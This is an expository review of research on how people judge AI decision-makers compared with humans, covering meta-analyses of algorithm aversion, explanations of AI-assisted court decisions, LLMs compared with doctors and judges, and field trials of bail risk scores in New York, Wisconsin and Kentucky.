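Watamura and colleagues excluded participants who got at least one of three simple questions about the story wrong. This removed more than half the participants in the first experiment and half in the second, leaving 787 and 860 people. Those who remained had read the story carefully, but they may differ from ordinary jurors in other ways.

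An earlier experiment by Watamura and others suggests that an AI judge's behaviour can affect how much people trust it. Participants watched clips of a trial in which a robot judge showed empathy towards the defendant, and they trusted it as much as a human judge. A developer could therefore close the fairness gap just by making a system sound sympathetic, without changing how it decides. People's trust would then depend on the system's manner, which doesn't show whether it treats defendants well.

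### Explanations and the wish to appeal

In a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, described in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), 859 British adults imagined losing a case in which the court had used AI. One group learned how the AI worked in general, a second how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

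Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI works, and to 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. These are large changes for a few lines of text, but people who got an explanation still leaned towards appealing.

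They are also much larger than the 0.30 points that understandable reasoning added in the bail study. The two studies measured different things and gave participants different information. Chen and colleagues only told people that someone could work out the reasoning, while the Dublin researchers gave people an actual explanation of a decision against them. All three Dublin groups read about AI-assisted decisions, so the study can't show whether an explanation makes people trust such a decision as much as one made by a judge alone.

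According to the researchers, explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. That feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This may be why a general description of how the AI works reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as an account of its recommendation did. The account is more useful to someone who has lost, because it might reveal a mistake that a general description can't, such as the AI relying on a wrong date or someone else's debt, and that would be a reason to appeal.

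Fewer appeals save courts money and spare people with hopeless cases the expense and the wait. But courts also find their mistakes through appeals. If an explanation discourages people with good grounds as much as people with none, it makes the process seem fairer while leaving more wrong decisions in place. To test for this, researchers would have to give people explanations of both correct and incorrect decisions, and check whether the intention to appeal falls only when the decision is correct.

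## What the meta-analyses find when the experiments are pooled

Some experiments find that people prefer a human decision-maker, others that they prefer a machine, and many are too small to settle the question. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect and work out why the results differ. Three large meta-analyses on this question appeared in 2025.

### How the averaging works

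Researchers search for studies that compare people's responses to a human and to a machine. They convert each result to an effect size in a common unit, usually Cohen's d, so they can combine fairness ratings with choices about whose forecast to use. They then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to precise ones, which mostly come from larger studies. One study often supplies several effect sizes because it tests several tasks or asks several questions. These tend to be similar, so the calculation must not treat them as independent.

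*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. The average d was −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14), which indicates a real but mild preference for humans. If ratings of humans and AI follow bell curves with the same spread, a random rating of the human is higher than a random rating of the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

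That average is a poor guide to any particular decision. If one experiment found a d of −0.6 for sentencing and another of the same size found 0.2 for sales forecasts, the average would be −0.2, which describes neither. The actual results ranged from −2.43 to 1.66, and about 96% of the variation reflected real differences between studies, not chance.

*Descriptive Statistics*, a summary of this meta-analysis's statistical results, also gives a prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78. The true effect in a new study of the same general kind would probably fall in this range, whereas the confidence interval concerns only the average effect. An effect of −1.20 means the human gets the higher rating 80% of the time, and an effect of 0.78 means the AI does 71% of the time. If the true effects also follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour the AI.

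*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found a similar average of −0.15, from 287 effect sizes and 119,358 participants. The meta-analyses probably include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Two conditions for preferring AI

To explain why the results vary so much, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *AI aversion or appreciation?* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. They tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

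When both conditions held, people favoured AI (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). Under the same assumptions as before, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than one of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and lower about 64% of the time in the second.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. These are the averages after the researchers removed eight outliers:

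| | No need to tailor the decision | Need to tailor the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI doesn't seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People were no more averse to AI when both conditions failed than when only one did. For decisions that seem to need tailoring, they were about as averse to a capable AI as to a less capable one. This casts some doubt on Chen and colleagues' prediction that the fairness gap for AI judges may vanish as evidence of algorithms' accuracy grows. If people think that a bail decision has to fit the defendant, better predictions may not reduce their aversion. But the top right-hand figure comes from only 27 effect sizes.

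The researchers also tested how emotional a task was, in place of how much tailoring it needed. When AI seemed more capable, people then showed no clear preference between AI and humans, whether or not the task was emotional. People seem to object to AI more because they expect it to treat them as a standard case than because they think it can't handle feelings.

Qin and colleagues' measurement of the two conditions has a weakness. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, a group of coders, rather than the participants in the original experiments, rated AI's capability and the need for personalization in each context. A coder may consider AI good at a task that participants in 2003 thought no computer could do. Coders may also share the participants' dislike of AI in some contexts and therefore rate it as less capable there. The two ratings help predict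 which experiments favour AI, but the results don't show that changing someone's beliefs would change their preference.

The table below illustrates how the framework might apply to four institutional decisions. Its middle columns contain plausible guesses about what people believe, not measurements.

| Decision | Does AI seem more capable? | Does it seem to need tailoring? | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|---|
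| Sentencing | No | Yes | Human |
| Diagnosis | People disagree | Yes | Human |
| Benefit eligibility: is income below the limit? | Yes | No | AI |
| Benefit eligibility: does an illness prevent work? | No | Yes | Human |
| Fraud detection across many claims | Yes | No | AI |

The entries for diagnosis and fraud detection match examples in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Benefit eligibility needs two rows because one application can involve both a calculation and a judgment about someone's life. Whether people would accept AI "in welfare" is therefore too broad a question.

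The answer can also depend on who is asked. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who sees ranking CVs as an impersonal chore, while the applicants see it as a decision about them. Similarly, an agency sees fraud detection as searching a million claims for odd patterns, but a claimant whose employer reported the wrong wages will want someone to look at her payslips.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

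Both of the other meta-analyses separate AI by how much it does on its own, which bears on whether people want it only to assist. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, though the second figure is not clearly different from zero. Li and colleagues compared AI that gives non-binding advice with AI that acts with little or no human intervention. Acceptance was about a third of a standard deviation lower for AI that acts, after adjusting for other differences between the studies, such as the AI's capability and the type of task.

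This is good evidence that people prefer AI that leaves the decision to a person. It doesn't show how much of the decision they would let AI make, because each meta-analysis used only two categories. An arrangement in which AI decides and a person reviews the decision fits neither of Li and colleagues' categories well, and Gallup's patients and the Max Planck participants gave mixed answers about it.

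Some of the preference for AI that advises may be a preference for making one's own decisions. In many experiments on advice, the participant receives the advice and can ignore it. A defendant whose judge consults a risk score can't ignore the score, so this preference wouldn't carry over to a court.

The results also depend on whether the AI is compared with a human expert. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not. Much of what researchers call a preference for humans may be a preference for experts. This would benefit judges and doctors, but it might not help a caseworker if claimants doubt that she knows the rules better than they do.

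Performance also matters, as Qin and colleagues' first condition would suggest. The average was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when they performed equally well, and −0.11 when the AI performed better, so even then people did not clearly prefer the AI.

### Does the method create the aversion?

Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it, and that it shrinks as studies become more realistic. Their own output gives this only weak support:

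| Feature of the study | Average d without it | Average d with it | Effect sizes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes place in the field | −0.21 | −0.25 | 21 |
| Participants' choices have real consequences | −0.22 | −0.16 | 52 |
| Measures actual behaviour | −0.23 | −0.14 | 67 |
| Each participant judges both the human and the AI | −0.19 | −0.38 | 47 |

Chance could easily explain the first three differences, and aversion was slightly stronger in field studies. Li and colleagues found that people accept AI more when they earn extra rewards, for instance for accuracy, but less when researchers measure what they do instead of what they think, so realism has no consistent effect in these data.

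The last row shows that the preference for the human was twice as strong when participants judged both decision-makers as when they saw only one. Qin and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but Li and colleagues found none. Zehnle and colleagues' result is also barely statistically significant, and they ran so many comparisons that one or two would probably reach that level by chance.

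If the difference is real, opposition to a proposal for AI judges could be stronger than dissatisfaction among the people whose cases the system later decides. Voters debating the proposal compare AI judges with human ones, while a defendant usually meets only one or the other.

Results for small groups of studies can conflict. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest toward robots, with an average effect size of −0.83, though only 13 of their effect sizes involved robots. Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated robots more than algorithms.

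### Is aversion fading?

Zehnle and colleagues grouped the experiments by publication date and by what they measured, such as beliefs, which include judgments of competence or performance. The latest studies date from 2023.

| Published | All results | Beliefs | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
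| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the most recent period, people no longer judged the AI less capable than the human, but they still felt more negatively about the AI and were less inclined to choose it. This fits the framework of Qin and colleagues, in which capability alone is not enough to make people prefer AI.

*Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, describes a steady decline in resistance, especially since ChatGPT and similar tools appeared in 2022. The figures don't show that. Aversion was no lower in 2015–2019 than before 2010, and it fell in a period that began almost three years before ChatGPT. Most of the experiments published by 2023 were probably run before ChatGPT was released.

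The experiments also changed over time. Later researchers may have chosen tasks that suit AI better, or looked for algorithm appreciation after Logg and colleagues made it a topic in 2019. Li and colleagues allowed for many such differences and still found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. That is slow, but over ten years it would add up to 0.2, enough to cancel the average aversion.

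Extending that line to the present would be risky. In the Ohio State polls, openness to AI in medical care fell by ten points between 2024 and 2026. Those polls measured something different, but they cover years that the meta-analyses don't.

### Measures to reduce aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of measures meant to reduce algorithm aversion. The measures reduced aversion on average, with an effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people meet the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55. At that size, there is about a 65% chance that a random person who experienced the measure would be more favourable to the algorithm than a random person who didn't.

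The average effect of these measures is about as large as the average aversion in Zehnle and colleagues' data, but that doesn't show that the measures would eliminate the aversion. The two figures come from different sets of studies, and researchers may test such measures mainly where aversion is strong enough to be worth reducing.

Capogrosso and colleagues suggest further tests of two simple measures: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither improves the algorithm. If a benefits office told claimants that most people found its software useful, they might accept its decisions more readily whether or not those decisions were right. That would help if the software was more accurate than the staff, but if it was less accurate, the software's mistakes would only become harder to notice.

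### Few courts, many consumers

Of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effect sizes, 28 concerned legal and public safety decisions and 15 concerned social welfare, together less than a tenth. Marketing journals supplied 116, compared with four each from law and public-sector journals. Qin and colleagues included a few studies on policing, government decisions and university admissions, but also studies of restaurant service and clothing recommendations.

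Aversion was stronger than the overall average of −0.21 in legal decisions and social welfare, but not in healthcare:

| Domain | Average d | How often a random rating of the human wins |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and public safety | −0.45 | 62% |
| Social welfare | −0.40 | 61% |
| Healthcare | −0.19 | 55% |
| Operations and management | −0.12 | 53% |

For a court or a welfare office, −0.4 is therefore a better starting estimate than −0.21, although Chen and colleagues found smaller gaps in their bail studies. The average for healthcare is closer to the one for business than to the one for law, and it isn't clearly different from zero. High stakes don't fully explain these differences between domains. Across all domains, the average was −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

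Publication bias could distort any of these averages if journals prefer striking results and experiments that find no difference between humans and AI go unpublished. Li and colleagues used only published work from higher-ranked outlets, though their statistical checks suggested little bias. Qin and colleagues also included unpublished studies. For tasks that seemed to need tailoring, they found that published studies were more favourable to AI than unpublished ones where AI seemed capable, and less favourable where it didn't. Because these differences run in opposite directions, no simple correction would fix both.

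The machines in these experiments are also out of date. The newest article in Qin and colleagues' pool is from 2022, and almost half of the effect sizes in Zehnle and colleagues' pool concern something labelled an "algorithm". A participant who read that word in 2019 may have pictured a formula that treats everyone alike. Someone who has since spent months discussing her illness with a chatbot may no longer assume that a machine can't take her circumstances into account, and she may also have seen it invent a fact. Either experience could change which decisions meet Qin and colleagues' two conditions, so researchers would have to measure those beliefs again before using the old averages to predict how people will respond to current systems.

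## Comparisons of accuracy: people, machines and the two together

In the experiments that Zehnle and colleagues pooled, participants did not clearly prefer AI even when it performed better than the human. Whether that reluctance harms them depends on how accurately people and machines decide. A patient who insists on a doctor loses nothing if the doctor is at least as accurate as the software, but could be seriously harmed if the doctor missed a disease that the software would have caught.

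### Formulas and experts

In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinician. Many psychologists found this hard to accept because the formulas were crude. A typical one gave fixed weights to a few facts and added them up, whereas a clinician could interview the person and interpret the answers.

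*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Nearly half the studies clearly favoured the formula, nearly half had no clear winner, and only eight favoured the clinician. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had an interview to draw on. This is evidence against the idea that a judge will predict better because she can see a defendant's remorse. Talking to the defendant gives her more information, but some of it may sway her without helping her predict what the defendant will do.

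Meehl accepted that the clinician should sometimes overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, as he usually does, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so the clinician should reject its prediction. This is a good reason to let a person make the final decision, provided that people can distinguish facts this important from the many details that only seem important.

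### Bail and the missing outcomes

For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning algorithm on hundreds of thousands of bail cases from New York City. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers could compare judges and the algorithm against the same goal. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest.

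Researchers see outcomes only for released defendants, so such estimates can make an algorithm look better than it is. For example, a judge might jail a man who has told the court officer that he plans to leave the state. If the database contains only his charge and record, the algorithm might rate him safe to release, and researchers would have no outcome to show that the judge was right.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, whose cases were similar because the courts assigned them more or less at random. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers can have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, to jail. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict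 judge, as it did in New York.

This test shows that the algorithm was better at choosing which additional defendants to jail, but not whether it could safely release people whom even lenient judges jail. The estimates of 25% and 42% therefore depend partly on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They also apply only to a court that always follows the algorithm, and in practice judges often overrule one.

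### How much experts disagree

Part of a formula's advantage over experts is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the unwanted variation in experts' judgments "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They describe a study in which 208 judges recommended punishments for the same 16 fictional cases. The judges unanimously recommended prison in only three. In one case the average prison term was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years. In medicine, two psychiatrists who independently diagnosed 426 hospital patients agreed on the illness only half the time.

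Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, because they only have to compare the experts with one another. Its effect on accuracy follows from a standard formula:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the distance between the average decision and the right one, and noise is the standard deviation of the decisions. A machine that always gives the same answer has no noise, but it can still be less accurate than a group of judges who disagree if its bias is large enough. Consistency alone is therefore not evidence of accuracy, although researchers who compare language models with judges sometimes treat it as such.

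### Language models and doctors

Diagnosis is a relatively fair test because the right answer often emerges later, from a biopsy or the course of the illness. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments, the most realistic of which used 79 cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each case, using the information available at the time. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a doctor or the model, they answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time.

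The table gives the share of cases in which each list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better doctor was nine cases on arrival and three at admission. Differences that small are uncertain, and two doctors can't represent the profession. The journal *Science* published a revised version of the study in 2026, with similar results. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the model was right or very close in 67% of early cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for doctors.

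Brodeur and colleagues' figures don't support their claim of superhuman performance in every experiment. In five cases about how to treat a patient, the earlier o1-preview model had a median score of 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. But its lead over doctors in six older diagnostic cases could be due to chance, and it wasn't clearly better than doctors at listing dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed.

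*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects to these comparisons because text-only cases make doctors compete on the AI's "home turf". The objection is weaker for the emergency cases, which came from real and often untidy records. Still, the two doctors couldn't examine the patients, and the model depended on notes by staff who could. The result is good evidence that o1 could give a second opinion from a patient's file, but much weaker evidence that a hospital could do without the person who examines the patient.

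In *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur told eWeek that a model might get the diagnosis right but also suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. The experiment did not test decisions about whom to treat first and whom to admit, which emergency department staff often have to make before they know what is wrong.

Earlier research was less favourable to AI. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI was right 52.1% of the time. Expert doctors did 15.8% better, and less experienced doctors did about as well as the AI. The most likely reason for the difference is that the models improved. Those studies tested models such as GPT-4, which had scored 72.9% on 70 published cases in earlier research. When Brodeur and colleagues gave the same cases to o1-preview, it scored 88.6%. OpenAI released o1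 in December 2024, so even the model tested in *Science* is well behind current systems.

### Language models and judges

Lawyers can at least partly agree on whether a ruling follows the law. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested whether judges' rulings do so by having 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the decision against the two defendants differed by 45%. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character.

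Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, so it behaved much more like the law students who had also taken part than like the judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like a judge, but none worked.

They later used AI models to repeat an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and had to work out which state's law applied. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made none.

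The researchers counted any departure from their reading of the law as a mistake. Some judges had to apply a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule, and they could be marked wrong for using the discretion it gave them. The human experiment was also public before the researchers tested the newer models, whose training data may have included it. Even so, it would be hard to argue that the judges did better on this task.

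Posner doubts that following the rules so strictly makes AI a better judge, and asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench. Judges can soften a rule that would lead to an unjust result, but the two experiments provide little evidence that judges use this freedom well. In the war crimes case they responded to a legally irrelevant description of the defendant, and in the accident case Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy.

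In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to decide by justice. An AI judge's rulings might therefore depend heavily on one sentence in its instructions, and whoever wrote that sentence would have more influence than any single judge.

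The models also varied much less than people did, but repeating the same question is an easy test of consistency. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how models judge an ordinary speaker's understanding of legal texts, and found that changing the question format could lead a model to a completely different conclusion. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. If two clerks could get opposite rulings by phrasing the question differently, the outcome of a case would depend on the wording of the question rather than on which judge heard it.

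A model can be consistent and still be biased. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, models acting as jurors in sexual assault cases varied less than people and were less likely to find the defendant guilty, but showed the same psychological biases. Newer or larger models may not be any fairer, since *LLMs on Trial* (2025) reports that neither a model's size nor its release date significantly affected how fairly it judged.

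Most of these tasks asked for a single choice based on facts that someone else had already established. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet on the qualifying exam for Poland's appeal body for public procurement. The exam, which includes writing a judgment, is closer to a judge's whole job. They concluded that these models could not yet replace human judges in such disputes. Later models may do better, but the exam illustrates that deciding a case involves more than choosing the right rule.

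### Who knows the right sentence?

A biopsy can show that a doctor's diagnosis was wrong, but no comparable test can show that a four-year prison sentence should have been six years. Researchers could check whether offenders who served longer sentences committed fewer crimes, but a sentence is also meant to reflect how blameworthy the offender is, and people disagree about how much that should count.

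*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The judges' average sentence served as the benchmark because there was no known correct sentence. All the models came closer to it than the judges did. The paper presents this as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges, on the reasoning that the models would also be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

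A model can be closer than a typical judge to the judges' average sentence without being more accurate. Suppose judges give an average of six years with a standard deviation of three, and a model always gives four. The model is two years from the average, so it is closer than a typical judge. If the right sentence is six years, the model's squared error is 2² = 4 and the judges' average squared error is 0² + 3² = 9, so the model is more accurate. If the right sentence is ten years, the model's error is 6² = 36 and the judges' is 4² + 3² = 25, so the judges are more accurate. The judges' average could also contain a prejudice that most of them share, and a model that copied it perfectly would get a perfect score when measured against that average.

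The study does show that the models' sentences varied less and stayed close to usual practice. A defendant who fears being assigned an unusually harsh judge might value that, though it is a different benefit from accuracy.

### When a person and a machine decide together

Participants in the Max Planck experiment expected an official and an algorithm working together to be more accurate than either alone, and most proposals to give AI a supporting role are based on the same hope. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested it with 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

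The table uses Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d. A positive number means that the combination did better.

| Combination compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where they were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

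People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The losses came from experiments in which AI alone beat people alone, where adding a person lowered the AI's performance by about half a standard deviation.

In each of two tasks from one of these experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone.

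Combined accuracy on the hotel task could have been much higher. If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.27 × 0.45). But people couldn't tell whose answer to use. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In Meehl's terms, they would be better at telling real broken legs from imagined ones.

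The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost performance in decisions between fixed options (−0.27), but gained some when people and AI created something together, such as a text or image (0.19, not clearly different from zero). Granting bail or refusing a benefit is a choice between options, while drafting a ruling is closer to creation. AI might therefore help a judge more with writing reasons than with reaching a decision, although the experiments didn't test court rulings.

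Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues think that dividing the work might help more, with AI doing only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments tried a fixed division like this, and the result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on.

This evidence is directly relevant to rules that limit AI to advice, because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. It is limited, though, because many participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) found that researchers often paid such workers a flat fee, which gave them no financial reason to be accurate, whereas a judge has more to lose from a careless decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect of the type of participant, but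 they also couldn't explain much of the variation between studies.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is also demanding, because the experimenters had measured both and knew which had performed better. A hospital that buys new software may not know whether the software is more accurate than its doctors on its own patients. If the hospital wrongly assumes that it is, leaving the software in charge could lead to more errors than having a doctor consult it.

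Newer studies with language models have mixed results. Brodeur and colleagues include figures from an experiment with six diagnostic cases, in which doctors had a median score of 74% with conventional resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so doctors who could use it gained little of its advantage. In five cases about treatment, the doctors' score rose from 34% to 41% with GPT-4, about the same as the 42% GPT-4 scored alone.

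The format of the AI's advice may explain some of the variation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a standard answer from the model raised doctors' accuracy in radiology cases by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. Format still had a large effect overall, which suggests that the earlier null result for explanations may not hold for language models. Earlier evidence on whether access to a model helps doctors is limited and mixed, according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*.

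AI advice therefore tends to make people more accurate than they are alone, which is a weaker benefit than supporters usually mean when they say that AI advice and a human decision combine the strengths of both. The combination is more accurate than both the person and the machine mainly on tasks where the person is already better than the machine, and there will probably be fewer such tasks as models improve. Where the machine is better, giving the person the final say will often make decisions less accurate, so defenders of that rule need another reason for it, such as having someone accountable for the result.

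Institutions can test whether people, software or the two together are most accurate on their own cases. A hospital could take a few hundred old cases with a confirmed diagnosis and compare its doctors alone, the software alone and the doctors with the software. A court could run a similar comparison on predictions of missed court dates, using Kleinberg's method to account for the defendants it jailed, who had no chance to miss one.

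## What happens in practice when a machine advises and an official decides

Participants in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled often made poor use of good advice from AI. Unlike those participants, officials know the work, often see facts that the software doesn't, and risk public blame for mistakes, so they might use advice better, or ignore it. Courts provide most of the field evidence, because some of them introduced pretrial risk scores in ways that let researchers compare similar cases.

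### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases a defendant on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested whether the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that Kentucky now uses, affects this choice. The tool rates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent crime, based on criminal history and age but not race or gender. A second formula combines these ratings with local considerations, such as how much misconduct the county will tolerate, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

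*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a court where staff calculated scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. Staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, so which scores the judge saw was essentially random. This lasted 30 months, which *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) places between 2017 and 2019. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

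Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both favoured a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and tool both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge was more lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
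| Judge was harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it. Seeing the recommendation led the judge to agree with it in about six more cases per 100. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups, so the court became neither harsher nor more lenient overall.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers needed to know how defendants would have behaved on a signature bond, which nobody can observe for those who got cash bail. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and the same unknown number in each, N, would behave well on a signature bond. Without the score, the judge grants 75 signature bonds, and 60 of these defendants behave well. She is too lenient with 15 defendants and too harsh with N − 60, for a total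 of N − 45 mistakes. With the score, she also grants 75, but 62 behave well. She is then too lenient with 13 and too harsh with N − 62, for a total of N − 49 mistakes. That is four fewer with the score, whatever N is.

In the real data, seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's error rate. Following the recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than the judge did, both for missed court dates and for violent crime, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with a large language model would have made the decisions worse, though their paper is from 2024 and current models may do better.

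This result may not contradict Kleinberg's finding that an algorithm chose better than New York's judges, because the Wisconsin comparison depends on the tool's threshold for recommending cash bail as well as its predictions. In cases where the judge saw no printout, the formula recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge set it 25.2% of the time. The county could have raised the threshold so that the tool recommended cash bail less often, without changing any defendant's score. The trial is good evidence against automatically following those particular recommendations, but much weaker evidence that the judge was better at ranking defendants by risk.

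The trial also covers only one county. A judge who sees scores in half her cases may learn from them and apply what she learned to the other half, which would hide some of the scores' effect. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same tool in Utah, where the researchers have all the information the judges had, including the affidavits stating the grounds for each arrest.

### Advice that judges follow less over time, or in some places

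Kentucky's experience suggests that an early evaluation can overstate a tool's effect. In the months after the state made judges consider risk scores, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared, according to research by law professor Megan Stevenson (The Intercept, 2020). She told the outlet that judges were returning to their "prior ways". Kentucky also replaced its tool in 2013, so habit may not explain the whole decline.

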